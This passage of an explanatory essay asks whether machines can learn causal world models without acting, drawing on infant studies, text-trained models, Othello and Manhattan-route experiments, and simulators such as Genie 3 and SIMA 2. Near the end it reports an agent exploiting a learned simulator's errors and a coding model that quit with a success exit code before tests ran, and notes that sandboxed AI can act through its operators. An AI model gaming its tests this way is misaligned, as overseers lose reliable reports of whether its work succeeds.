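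Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian found in 1992 that wariness depends more on crawling experience than on age. No more than about half of the infants avoided the deep side after 11 days of crawling, but most did after 41 days, whether they had started crawling early or late. The deep side also raised the heart rate of infants who couldn't crawl but had practised in a wheeled baby walker, which suggests fear.

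Early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways, so a randomised experiment is more convincing. In 2013 Audun Dahl, Campos and their colleagues randomly chose infants who couldn't yet crawl to practise driving a motorised cart. The drivers became warier of heights than infants who hadn't driven. They also became better at sensing their own movement from how the scene slides past, and this seemed to explain much of their wariness. Falls didn't explain it, so the infants weren't simply learning from their mistakes.

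This is good evidence that moving around changes how an infant responds to heights. To show that the infant has to steer, researchers would need to compare the infants who drove the cart with infants who rode in it while somebody else steered. To explain why baby walkers and motorised carts have this kind of effect, *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* suggests that infants may only need to experience their own movement together with the scene sliding past many times, and that steering may help by directing their attention. This explanation is speculative, but it agrees with what Walk and his colleagues found in kittens.

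What infants learn also seems specific to one way of moving. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that infants who had learned to avoid a risky drop while crawling didn't automatically avoid it once they began to walk. They seem to have learned what their bodies could manage while crawling, rather than that drops are dangerous, which they would still have known when they stood up. They couldn't have learned this only by watching other people, because it depends on their own strength and balance. Nikulin and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated robots, where action labels from one body didn't help with video of others.

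Infants can also take warnings from other people. *Decisions at the Brink* describes a famous study in which one-year-olds faced an apparent drop of 30 centimetres, covered by safety glass, with their mothers on the far side. When the mothers looked happy, 74% of the infants crossed, and when the mothers looked afraid, none did. The article criticises the study for several reasons, and infants might have behaved differently at a real drop. But if a mother's expression can stop an infant from crossing, the infant's behaviour at the edge is a poor measure of what it has learned about depth on its own.

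### Sticky mittens

Infants usually begin to reach for things successfully at four to six months. In 2002 Amy Needham and her colleagues gave younger infants, aged three to four months, mittens covered in one side of Velcro and light toys covered in the other, so that a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy. After ten minutes of this a day for two weeks, the infants made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for infants without the training.

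In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham tested whether a much shorter session with the mittens, of 200 seconds, would change how three-month-olds understand other people. Each infant watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball, until the infant lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. An infant who thinks the person wants the bear should be surprised by a reach for the ball, even though the hand goes to the same place as before. Only the infants who had already worn the mittens looked longer at the reach for the new toy.

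van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed Needham's. They found only five studies with independent data on whether the mittens improve reaching and grasping. Two found an immediate improvement, one found an improvement only two months later and on a different measure, and two found none. Even one of the positive results is doubtful. The infants with mittens went from spending 12% of the time reaching and grasping to 30%, while those who only watched a parent move the toys went from 5% to 12%. In proportion, the two groups improved almost equally.

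The largest test of sticky mittens found no benefit. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) published their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, watching or no training. Over two weeks, the average number of trials with a reach rose from 2.5 to 4.0 out of eight, by about the same amount in every group. Stickiness may never have been the important part. In another experiment (*Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*), only infants who practised with mittens that did not stick reached significantly more than untrained infants.

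The evidence about understanding other people is stronger. van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples in which mittens had an effect, and in some of these, infants who had only watched did not benefit. *Infant action understanding*, a 2024 study of 80 nine-month-olds, found a similar effect in older infants. Infants who had practised pulling in a toy with a cane were more likely to copy the goal of an adult who used one. The two groups had paid equal attention to the demonstration, so attention doesn't explain the difference.

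But infants don't apply what they learn with mittens very widely. The effect disappeared when the person in the test reached for toys that the infants hadn't trained with. In the study closest to the question of world models, infants aged four and a half months watched one ball strike another. Only those who had used sticky mittens rather than ordinary ones noticed when the causal sequence was reversed, and even they couldn't apply this to new situations.

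### What infants know before they can reach

Sticky mittens give infants information as well as practice in moving. An infant who touches a toy and sees it stick learns that touching has effects, which a film might also teach. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested this with 152 three-month-olds who couldn't yet reach. The infants watched a person reach over a barrier to touch a ball, which lit up. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected the person to reach straight for the ball rather than in the same needless arc. They had no such expectation if the hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up by itself.

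Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, then tested 117 infants in five experiments, again using the bear and the ball. They noticed that the person in the usual film always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so either the toy or the place could be the goal. After a film like this, three-month-olds looked for 22 seconds on average whether the person reached for a new toy or to a new place. In other films, the person reached for the same toy wherever it was, or to the same place whatever was there. The infants learned the right goal from each of these films without using mittens.

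The infants in earlier studies may have failed because the film didn't contain the information they needed. Moving the toys between reaches is a small experiment that separates two explanations that otherwise can't be told apart. The researchers designed it, so the infants only had to watch. A mitten may help in a different way, by giving an infant a reason to expect hands to reach for objects.

In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) reanalysed individual data from 650 infants in eight papers, including the mitten studies. The most important factors were whether the action infants saw had a visible effect on contact and whether it clearly showed the person's goal. In *Exploring infant action processing*, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) likewise note that the benefit of mittens may come from the information infants gain rather than from the movement itself. Action may still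 add something, because when Liu and her colleagues combined their experiments with earlier ones, the effects were larger in infants who had worn mittens.

Infants also learn about objects before they can handle them. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant Perception of Object Unity*, found that when the middle of a rod is hidden behind a block, four-month-olds treat the two visible ends as one rod if they move together. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the rod itself has to move, and that a shift in its image caused by the infant's own movement isn't enough. Infants can therefore tell an object's motion from their own months before they can crawl, though unlike a camera, they have a sense of balance to help them.

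Newborns fail this test. Schlesinger (2007) describes research by Dima Amso and Scott Johnson that links later success to skill in moving the eyes and choosing what to look at. If this is right, action may matter well before infants can reach, because they select what they see by moving their eyes. Even three-month-olds are not purely passive learners, so the studies of infants who can't reach show only that this learning doesn't require reaching.

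All of this depends on measuring how long infants look, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret looking times. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) mention doubts about how much control young infants have over their eyes. An infant might also stare at a picture because it looks different, without finding it impossible. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies, found that both perceptual and conceptual novelty affect looking. Long looks are therefore some evidence of what infants expect, but no single experiment of this type is conclusive.

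### Children who can barely move

Children with severe physical disabilities provide a longer-term test of how limited movement affects learning. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, is the most informative condition because it mostly spares the brain. Cerebral palsy is harder to interpret because the brain injury that limits movement can also affect thinking directly.

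In 2002 Arnold von Gontard and his colleagues gave a reasoning test to 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy. Their average IQ was about 110, slightly higher than the averages for their unaffected siblings and for other healthy children. Many had never walked, though some could. This is strong evidence that people can develop normal abstract reasoning with very little movement of their own.

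This is weaker evidence about physical prediction, because the test used patterns on paper. Most of these children could also use their hands to some extent, and all of them could ask other people to do things for them. However, Graziela Polido and her colleagues reported in 2017 that children with the most severe form, in which infants never sit up, did worse than healthy children at matching pairs of pictures on a screen they controlled with their eyes. But these children often depend on ventilators and have few chances to play or go to school, and the disease may also affect their brains. No study can isolate the effect of not moving, and all participants must be able to move something to answer.

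Studies of kittens and infants show which abilities suffer when an animal can't act. The clearest losses are in guiding the body, such as choosing where to step. Their brains evolved in bodies that move, so their attention may depend on movement in a way that a machine's training need not. Researchers can test whether a machine has the same needs by training it on what a child sees.

### A camera on a child's head

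Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera. The video was recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old and covered about 1% of the child's waking life. One network turned video frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for the words people said. Training made the two lists similar when a frame and a phrase came from the same moment, and different when they didn't.

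The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's world. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of unfamiliar examples, it scored only about 35%. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained models on up to 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. These models performed about 70% as well as one trained on a standard collection of over a million photographs.

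A passive learner can learn a good deal from what one child sees. But recognising a ball is different from predicting where it will roll, and the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on children's video did no better than chance on physics.

The children also chose much of these models' visual input. Kretch, Franchak and Adolph (2014) compared the views of crawling and walking infants. Crawlers saw more floor and less wall, and had to crane their necks or sit up to see people and toys. Walkers could look straight ahead at their caregivers. A child who picks up a toy and turns it over also films it up close from many angles.

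The choices toddlers make as they play can make video from their viewpoint better for training. In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Sven Bambach and colleagues put cameras on toddlers and their parents while they played together. Networks trained on the toddlers' views learned to recognise the toys better than networks trained on the parents' views of the same games. The networks made no choices, so the advantage came entirely from the data. But those data came from toddlers who were exploring, and video from a camera fixed to the wall might have been much less useful.

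A model trained on video from a child's camera is in nearly the same position as the carried kitten. It receives the child's view but not the commands that moved the child's head and hands. Researchers can't give a carried kitten its partner's commands, but they could add motion sensors to the camera and train one model with the recorded movements and another without them. Neither model would have moved anything itself, so if the first were much better at predicting what happens to objects, the carried kitten's problem would look like missing information.

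## Causal knowledge learned from text

A model trained only on text has no direct access to objects or movement, but its training text describes many actions. Suppose Ana learns about plants only by reading forty years of letters to a gardening magazine. Some letters only describe plants, while others report what happened after the writer stopped watering for a week or moved a pot indoors. Ana could learn some of the effects of watering from these letters without watering anything herself.

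In 2018 Judea Pearl argued that a system that only optimises some property of its training data can learn associations but not causes, whatever the property is. He withdrew part of this claim in an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), saying he had overlooked the possibility that text in a training set itself contains causal information.

Pearl gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which a captain signals a firing squad, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman hadn't fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl gave the answer an A+ but denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected it to need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. According to a summary of a later interview, *Aleksander Molak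 interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors". So Pearl now accepts that text contains causal knowledge, but he doubts that a language model can do much more than repeat it.

### Reports of other people's experiments

Text contains many reports of interventions. A medical journal reports what happened when researchers gave a drug to a random half of their patients. Someone on a repair forum writes that the lamp stayed dark after they replaced the fuse but lit when they replaced the bulb. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can infer from observations alone, so it doesn't rule out learning causes from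 text.

Text also often gives the reason for an action, which a video seldom does. If the person on the forum changed the fuse first because it was the cheapest part, the choice is not evidence of what was wrong with the lamp. A commenter in *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly says that the data can contain what an agent knew, what it decided, what it did and what resulted. A learner that has all four can avoid some of the confounding that affects silent recordings.

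*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) compares the training of language models to the experimental method. An experimenter changes one circumstance at a time to see whether it makes a difference. A language model is trained on the same words in a huge range of contexts, and can learn which changes in the context alter what follows. From thousands of recipes, for example, it could learn that cakes made without baking powder tend to be flat. But cooks don't leave it out at random, and may do so mostly when the cake is meant to be flat. Comparing texts therefore can't replace an experiment unless the texts report one or explain the cook's choice.

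### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) developed the sceptical view in detail in *Causal Parrots*. You can learn that it gets colder as you climb by measuring the temperature at many altitudes and inferring the relationship under some assumptions. You can also learn it by reading Wikipedia, where the causal fact is already part of the data. A language model trained on such text can learn the fact as a correlation between a question and its answer.

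Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating causal facts from their training text. On this view, a model is a "causal parrot" that can't derive new causal facts. This would explain why a model can answer one causal question correctly and repeat a common falsehood in response to the next. But they admit that tracing a model's correct answers back to its training text is hardly feasible, so they couldn't test the conjecture directly.

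Some of their own results count against a strict version of it. They asked several models about chains of invented causes with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", so the models had no facts to repeat. GPT-4, the newest model they tested, answered all six of these questions correctly. It may still have been repeating a familiar form of argument, that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.

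In a harder test, a model must answer a type of question about a system that its training data didn't include for that system. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style model on data from simple linear causal systems with Gaussian noise. For some systems, the training data included the results of interventions but no counterfactual questions. The model could still answer counterfactual questions about those systems.

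Suppose that in one such system Y is twice X plus some noise, and that on one occasion X was 1 and Y was 3. The noise must have been 1, so if X had been 3, Y would have been 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. A model that only repeated the usual result of setting X to 3 would answer 6. To get 7, a model has to combine information about this system with a method learned from other systems. Training a model to predict the next token can therefore teach it to do more than repeat its training text, at least when the data are as tidy as these.

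### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues give a formal argument that a passive learner could also learn how to find out things that its training data don't contain. In their argument, the learner trains on recordings of an expert working on many systems, each with different causal connections. On each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and observes the results, then uses those results to reach a goal.

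The first half is easy to copy because the expert always goes through the variables in the same way. Doing this on a new system gives the learner all the information it needs to work out the system's causal structure, given some assumptions about the system. So it could in principle do the second half correctly too. But a network might not learn to use the results in practice, so the researchers tested whether one would.

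In the first experiment, each system had five variables, A to E, with different connections and a different amount of noise. The agent could make five interventions and then had to make a given variable as large as possible. It trained only by imitating recordings of an expert. In all 1,277 causal structures that could appear in training, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D was on the strongest causal path to E, and the agent had to discover this from its own interventions and use it.

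The agent got close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far, or acting on the variable most strongly correlated with the target. It did much worse when it could only watch the system before acting, or could not explore at all. It also generalised less well when the training data contained 428 causal structures instead of 1,277, and did poorly with 195.

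In another experiment, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue indicated which five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and not to test the others, even for sets of variables that had never appeared together in training.

The learner could see the experiments from which the expert learned each system's structure, so Ortega and colleagues' warning about imitating an expert who knows more than the learner doesn't apply here. The warning would still apply to many human experts.

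### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game with coloured shapes, which the agent saw as pictures. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined the reward in each round. If it was shape, the agent earned a reward for picking the object with a unique shape. A "magic wand" let the agent change an object's features, so it could make one object stand out in colour, pick it, and see whether it earned a reward. After three such trials, the agent had to choose among objects that each stood out by a different feature.

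During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations of what each trial had shown, for example that shape was the feature that mattered. Without these explanations, it didn't learn or generalise as readily.

In a further version, each rewarded object in the training data was unique in colour, shape and texture, so only the explanations contained the causal information about which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and agents that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Presumably a false explanation would have influenced the agents just as much, so a learner that relies on explanations also has to judge whether they are true.

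The researchers then turned the game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, followed by a new game in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

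This is evidence that a model can learn from text to use the results of experiments, but the task was quite easy. The example games always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, and the results were worse without a fixed order. Chinchilla could therefore copy a schedule of experiments instead of designing one. The researchers also picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, based on games about the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that passive learning isn't as good as active learning, which can be much more efficient.

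### A board game and a city map

Researchers can also look inside a model for a representation of the world that produced its data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), an early and influential example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. The model never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

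A classifier could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers could also control the model's predictions by editing the activity to change the colour of a disc. So the model had a representation of the board and used it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models also learned the layout of the board.

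But a model can predict legal moves well even if it represents the world behind them poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model was trained on shortest routes. Its top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

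Vafa and colleagues then forced the models to take detours. At each step, a random legal turn could replace the model's choice, after which the model had to find another way to the destination. Each forced turn is in effect an intervention, which tests whether the model can still track its location after a turn it would not have made.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
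|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The figures are the share of trips completed with legal turns. The model trained on random walks had far more data, 91 million routes against 2.9 million for the first model. But a third model, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, did no better under detours than the first, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the difference. If a driver always takes the best route, the data contain no examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

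Even the random-walk model failed another test by Vafa and colleagues. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the model often treated them differently. When the researchers drew the map implied by the model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the true map.

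Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy, and when they edited the model's internal representation of its position, its next turn usually changed to suit the new position. The map was good, but the model sometimes lost track of its position, mainly on long trips when it was still far from the destination. When they strengthened the internal signal for its true position, it completed 72% of trips in their hardest detour test, up from 63%.

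A model can fail a test of behaviour and still have an accurate map. But Beckmann and colleagues' results also support part of the original criticism. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 13% of the intersections to the same standard. It had learned roughly which way its destination lay, but not much of the street map. The same pattern appears in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games failed immediately under detours, while one trained on random games handled them almost perfectly.

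### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned about gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even for new solar systems.

To test the model, the researchers then gave it a small amount of data on a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. Under Newton's laws, everything about an orbit follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that has learned this should treat two orbits alike when these quantities are alike, but this one often didn't. The researchers also trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions.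 The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar model to learn forces in a simplified version of the problem. They gave it exact coordinates instead of sorting positions into thousands of bins, added noise to its inputs during training, and limited its input to the two most recent positions. They could then read the force almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. A model given 100 positions instead represented the dimensions of the ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

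The model that fitted ellipses was also better at predicting far ahead, so lower prediction error didn't lead to the deeper explanation. The researchers reached that explanation by building in an assumption they knew to be true, that a planet's next position depends only on its last two. This fits the theory of causal inference, in which observations aren't enough to identify causes without assumptions or interventions. A language model can more easily learn Newton's law from a physics textbook, but it then has to apply the law correctly.

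Causal knowledge can be harder to learn from text because writers often mention an effect before its cause. *CausalNTP* (2026) shows that ordinary next-token training doesn't reliably teach a model to predict from causes when the text it is used on follows a different order from its training text, whichever order the training text follows. It proposes an extra training step that teaches the model to make the same predictions from text in other orders as it makes from text in causal order.

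### Why current products are weak evidence

Researchers have built many tests of how well the best current models answer causal questions. *InterveneBench* (2026) covers reasoning about interventions and the design of studies in real social systems, and *The Illusion of What If* (2026) evaluates counterfactual reasoning. *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how agents built on language models acquire causal evidence and act on it, while *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that do data science.

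Such tests are useful to people who want to rely on these models, but a high score wouldn't show that text alone was enough. Most current products first learn to predict text, then learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Many also run code and search the web, so they see the results of their own actions. If one of them designs a good experiment, it may have learned how by experimenting. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model may know something and fail to use it, as the taxi model did.

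A clean test needs a base model, which has trained only on predicting text, and questions whose answers aren't in that text. Zečević and colleagues suspected that an earlier version of some of their questions had entered GPT-4's training data, which would have made its answers hard to interpret.

One solution is to invent a machine, such as the earlier chain of three lamps, in which Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with a 10% error rate. Experimenters could write thousands of documents describing the machine on ordinary days and on days when somebody forced a single lamp on or off, then continue training the base model on them. No document would mention forcing two lamps at once. They would then ask the model how often Y is on if somebody forces X on and Z off.

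The answer is 10%, because Y copies Z and ignores X. A model that only repeated its documents might answer 82%, the figure they report for forcing X on. A second copy of the model would read only about ordinary days, without interventions. Those documents would not settle whether the answer was 10% or 50%, because the chain might run the other way. If the first model did well on many such machines and the second didn't, the first must have learned causal structure from written reports of interventions and used it to predict the result of one that nobody had tried.

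The experimenters could then train the same model by reinforcement and test it again to measure what acting adds. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment is close to the first part of this test, but it used artificial data about simple systems rather than ordinary prose.

### What people write down

Text can carry causal knowledge that people gained by acting and then wrote down. This includes much of medicine, engineering and cooking, along with many failed attempts. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that patterns in scientific writing reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes. That is often true, but even honest reports can mislead a reader because people choose what to write about.

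For example, suppose 200 gardeners spray milk on mildewed leaves, and half the plants recover, as they would have without the milk. If 20 of the 100 gardeners whose plants recover write to Ana's magazine, and only 5 of the others do, 80% of the letters report a success. To correct this bias, a system that records each letter as a claim with a source, as Bengio proposes, would also have to estimate how many gardeners never wrote. A published trial that reports every result would also correct it.

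Other knowledge never gets into words. A potter can explain that wet clay slumps, but probably can't say how hard to press as the wall of a pot gets thinner. It is similarly hard to say how tightly to hold a slippery cup, or where to put a foot on a loose slope. People could measure some of this, but have seldom had a reason to. A model trained only on text should therefore know more about which drugs lower blood pressure than about how to pick up a pill bottle.

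Text also contains no results from interventions that nobody has tried. Sometimes a written theory can predict those results. Engineers used Newton's laws to plan journeys to the Moon before anyone had made one, and a model that had learned those laws from books could in principle do the same. But if no theory predicts what a new compound does to the liver, nobody can learn it by reading until someone has tested the compound and written down the result.

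## Letting an agent learn only inside a simulator

An agent that acts only in a simulator can pursue goals and try things that nobody has written down, and its mistakes damage only simulated things. People can then use what it has learned. This looks like a compromise between Sutton, who wants machines to learn from their own actions, and Bengio, who wants a predictor that doesn't act.

A simulator also makes interventions easy to try. After one intervention, the agent can reset the simulator to the same moment, with the same random numbers, and try another. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. But the results are only as accurate as the simulator's rules. These may come from people who know physics, from a network trained on video, or from the thing the agent is learning about, as when it runs a program to see what the program does.

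### Physics written by hand

A hand-written simulator stores the position, speed and mass of each object and uses equations to calculate what happens next. The equations include numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction between a robot's fingers and a cup, so engineers often draw these numbers at random for each simulated attempt. This method is called domain randomisation.

Suppose two fingers hold a cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, the cup stays up when 2μF ≥ 3. An agent that trains in a simulator only with μ = 0.5 can learn to press with 3 newtons. It will then drop a real cup with μ = 0.3, which needs 5 newtons. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.8 during training, an agent that always uses the same force must press with at least 7.5 newtons to hold every cup, which might crush a paper one. An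 agent with a memory can do better by learning to find out the friction, starting gently and tightening its grip if the cup slips.

In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The agent trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Whenever it coped with the current range of sizes, frictions and other values, the program widened the range. The real hand carried out all the moves for a fully scrambled cube in 20% of attempts, and at least half of the moves in 60%. The researchers could also estimate some of the randomised values from the network's memory, so the agent had learned something about the world it was in as well as how to move.

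### Worlds learned from video

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world frame by frame from a description and a player's actions. It doesn't use a game engine, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory goes back up to a minute. An agent in such a world may have a goal, but Genie 3 isn't given that goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions.

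*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that practised in these worlds. Without further training, two versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks across ten games and research environments. The team built the agent by training the smaller version mostly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as people.

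After that, the agent could improve without more human recordings:

1. Gemini looks at the scene and proposes a task.
2. The agent attempts it with a simulated keyboard and mouse.
3. Another copy of Gemini watches the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts.

The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in a Viking survival game that was new to it, and eventually at all of them. It also practised in city scenes in Genie 3, on tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly every practice task, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes where it hadn't practised.

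Gemini seems to have both guided and measured this improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. That can't be the whole explanation, because after practising in the Viking game the agent also got much further when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour. However, Genie 3 had already learned its world model from video, and the agent's practice didn't change it. The experiment shows that a world model can improve an agent, but it didn't test whether an agent's practice can improve a world model.

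In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (October 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Gemini models. Objects and details can still drift in longer sessions, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* and Google acknowledges. One demonstration shows a humanoid robot playing checkers, but Google's launch examples don't compare the simulated physics with measurements or show that a robot trained in the simulation would work as well in the real world.

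### Programs, proofs and games

Some environments have no gap between the simulation and the thing it simulates. If an agent runs a program and sees it print 7, it has observed the program's real behavior. Likewise, a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. AlphaProof, which learned from such feedback, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have done much better.

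DeepMind's MuZero (2019) is the clearest case of a world model learned by acting in an exact environment. It played board games against itself to learn a model of what its moves led to, then used that model to look ahead. At Go, chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero, an earlier system whose programmers had built in the rules. But MuZero's model was narrow, because it had to predict only rewards, promising moves and the likely winner, and didn't need to reproduce the board.

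An agent in an exact environment can discover facts that nobody knew, such as what a program does with an unusual input. But these facts are about programs, proofs and games, and the agent cannot learn from any number of them how watering affects tomatoes.

### What simulated experience can't reveal

A simulator of the physical world can teach only what follows from the knowledge that went into it. Write W for the facts about the real world, S for the simulator and D for the records of what an agent did there. If the agent started with no knowledge of its own, then

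P(W | S, D) = P(W | S).

An agent's records of acting in a simulator depend on the real world only through the simulator, so someone who fully understood the simulator would learn nothing more about the world from them. For SIMA 2, which uses Gemini, that person would also have to know what Gemini learned from its training data. The records are still useful, because nobody fully understands a complicated simulator.

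Domain randomisation has the same limit. It prepares an agent for unknown values of friction, but not for effects the simulator leaves out. For example, a film of water might make the friction on a real cup depend on how fast the cup is sliding. If the simulator has no equation for that, the agent won't encounter it even in 13,000 years of simulated practice.

A learned simulator can give the wrong result even when an experiment is perfectly designed. For example, a simulator might be trained on the footage of umbrellas and wet pavement without the sky, with "open the umbrella" as an action. An agent inside it tosses a coin a million times and opens the umbrella on heads. The ground is wet on 79% of heads and 5% of tails, because the simulator learned those figures from the footage. In the real town, the ground would be wet 30% of the time either way. Randomising the agent's actions doesn't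 remove the confounding the simulator learned, and more trials would only make the agent more confident in the wrong result.

Broader data do help. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars, describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, the simulator can show a tornado or an elephant on the road, which Waymo's cars have almost never encountered. It can also replay a real drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on how other drivers would have reacted, which the simulator can only extrapolate from its data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues more generally that the variety of physical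 experience in the training data limits a world model in a way that extra computing power can't overcome.

### Winning through the simulator's mistakes

Agents also learn things in simulators that aren't true anywhere else. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found this in 2018 in *World Models*, the paper that popularised the term. They trained a network on 10,000 random plays of a game based on Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained an agent entirely inside the network's version of the game, and the agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

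As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the simulator's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived. An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the actual game.

| Temperature | In the learned simulator | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
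| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was nearly perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random in the actual game. A higher temperature makes the simulator more random, so the agent has a harder time exploiting any particular error in it, but too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. The researchers had to test agents in the actual game to find the best temperature, because the simulator scores alone would have led them to pick the worst one.

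Exact environments have a version of this problem too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model trained by reinforcement learning to write programs, which were checked by tests. The model learned to make a program quit with the exit code for success before all the tests had run. The computer reported the exit code correctly, but the training setup wrongly treated it as proof that the program worked.

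### Does the agency stay inside?

An agent training in Genie 3 can do little harm, since its actions are keystrokes sent to a video generator. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a sandboxed AI can affect the world through the people who operate it. This is a minor worry for an agent that only plays Go, but a larger one for an agent like SIMA 2, which talks to its users.

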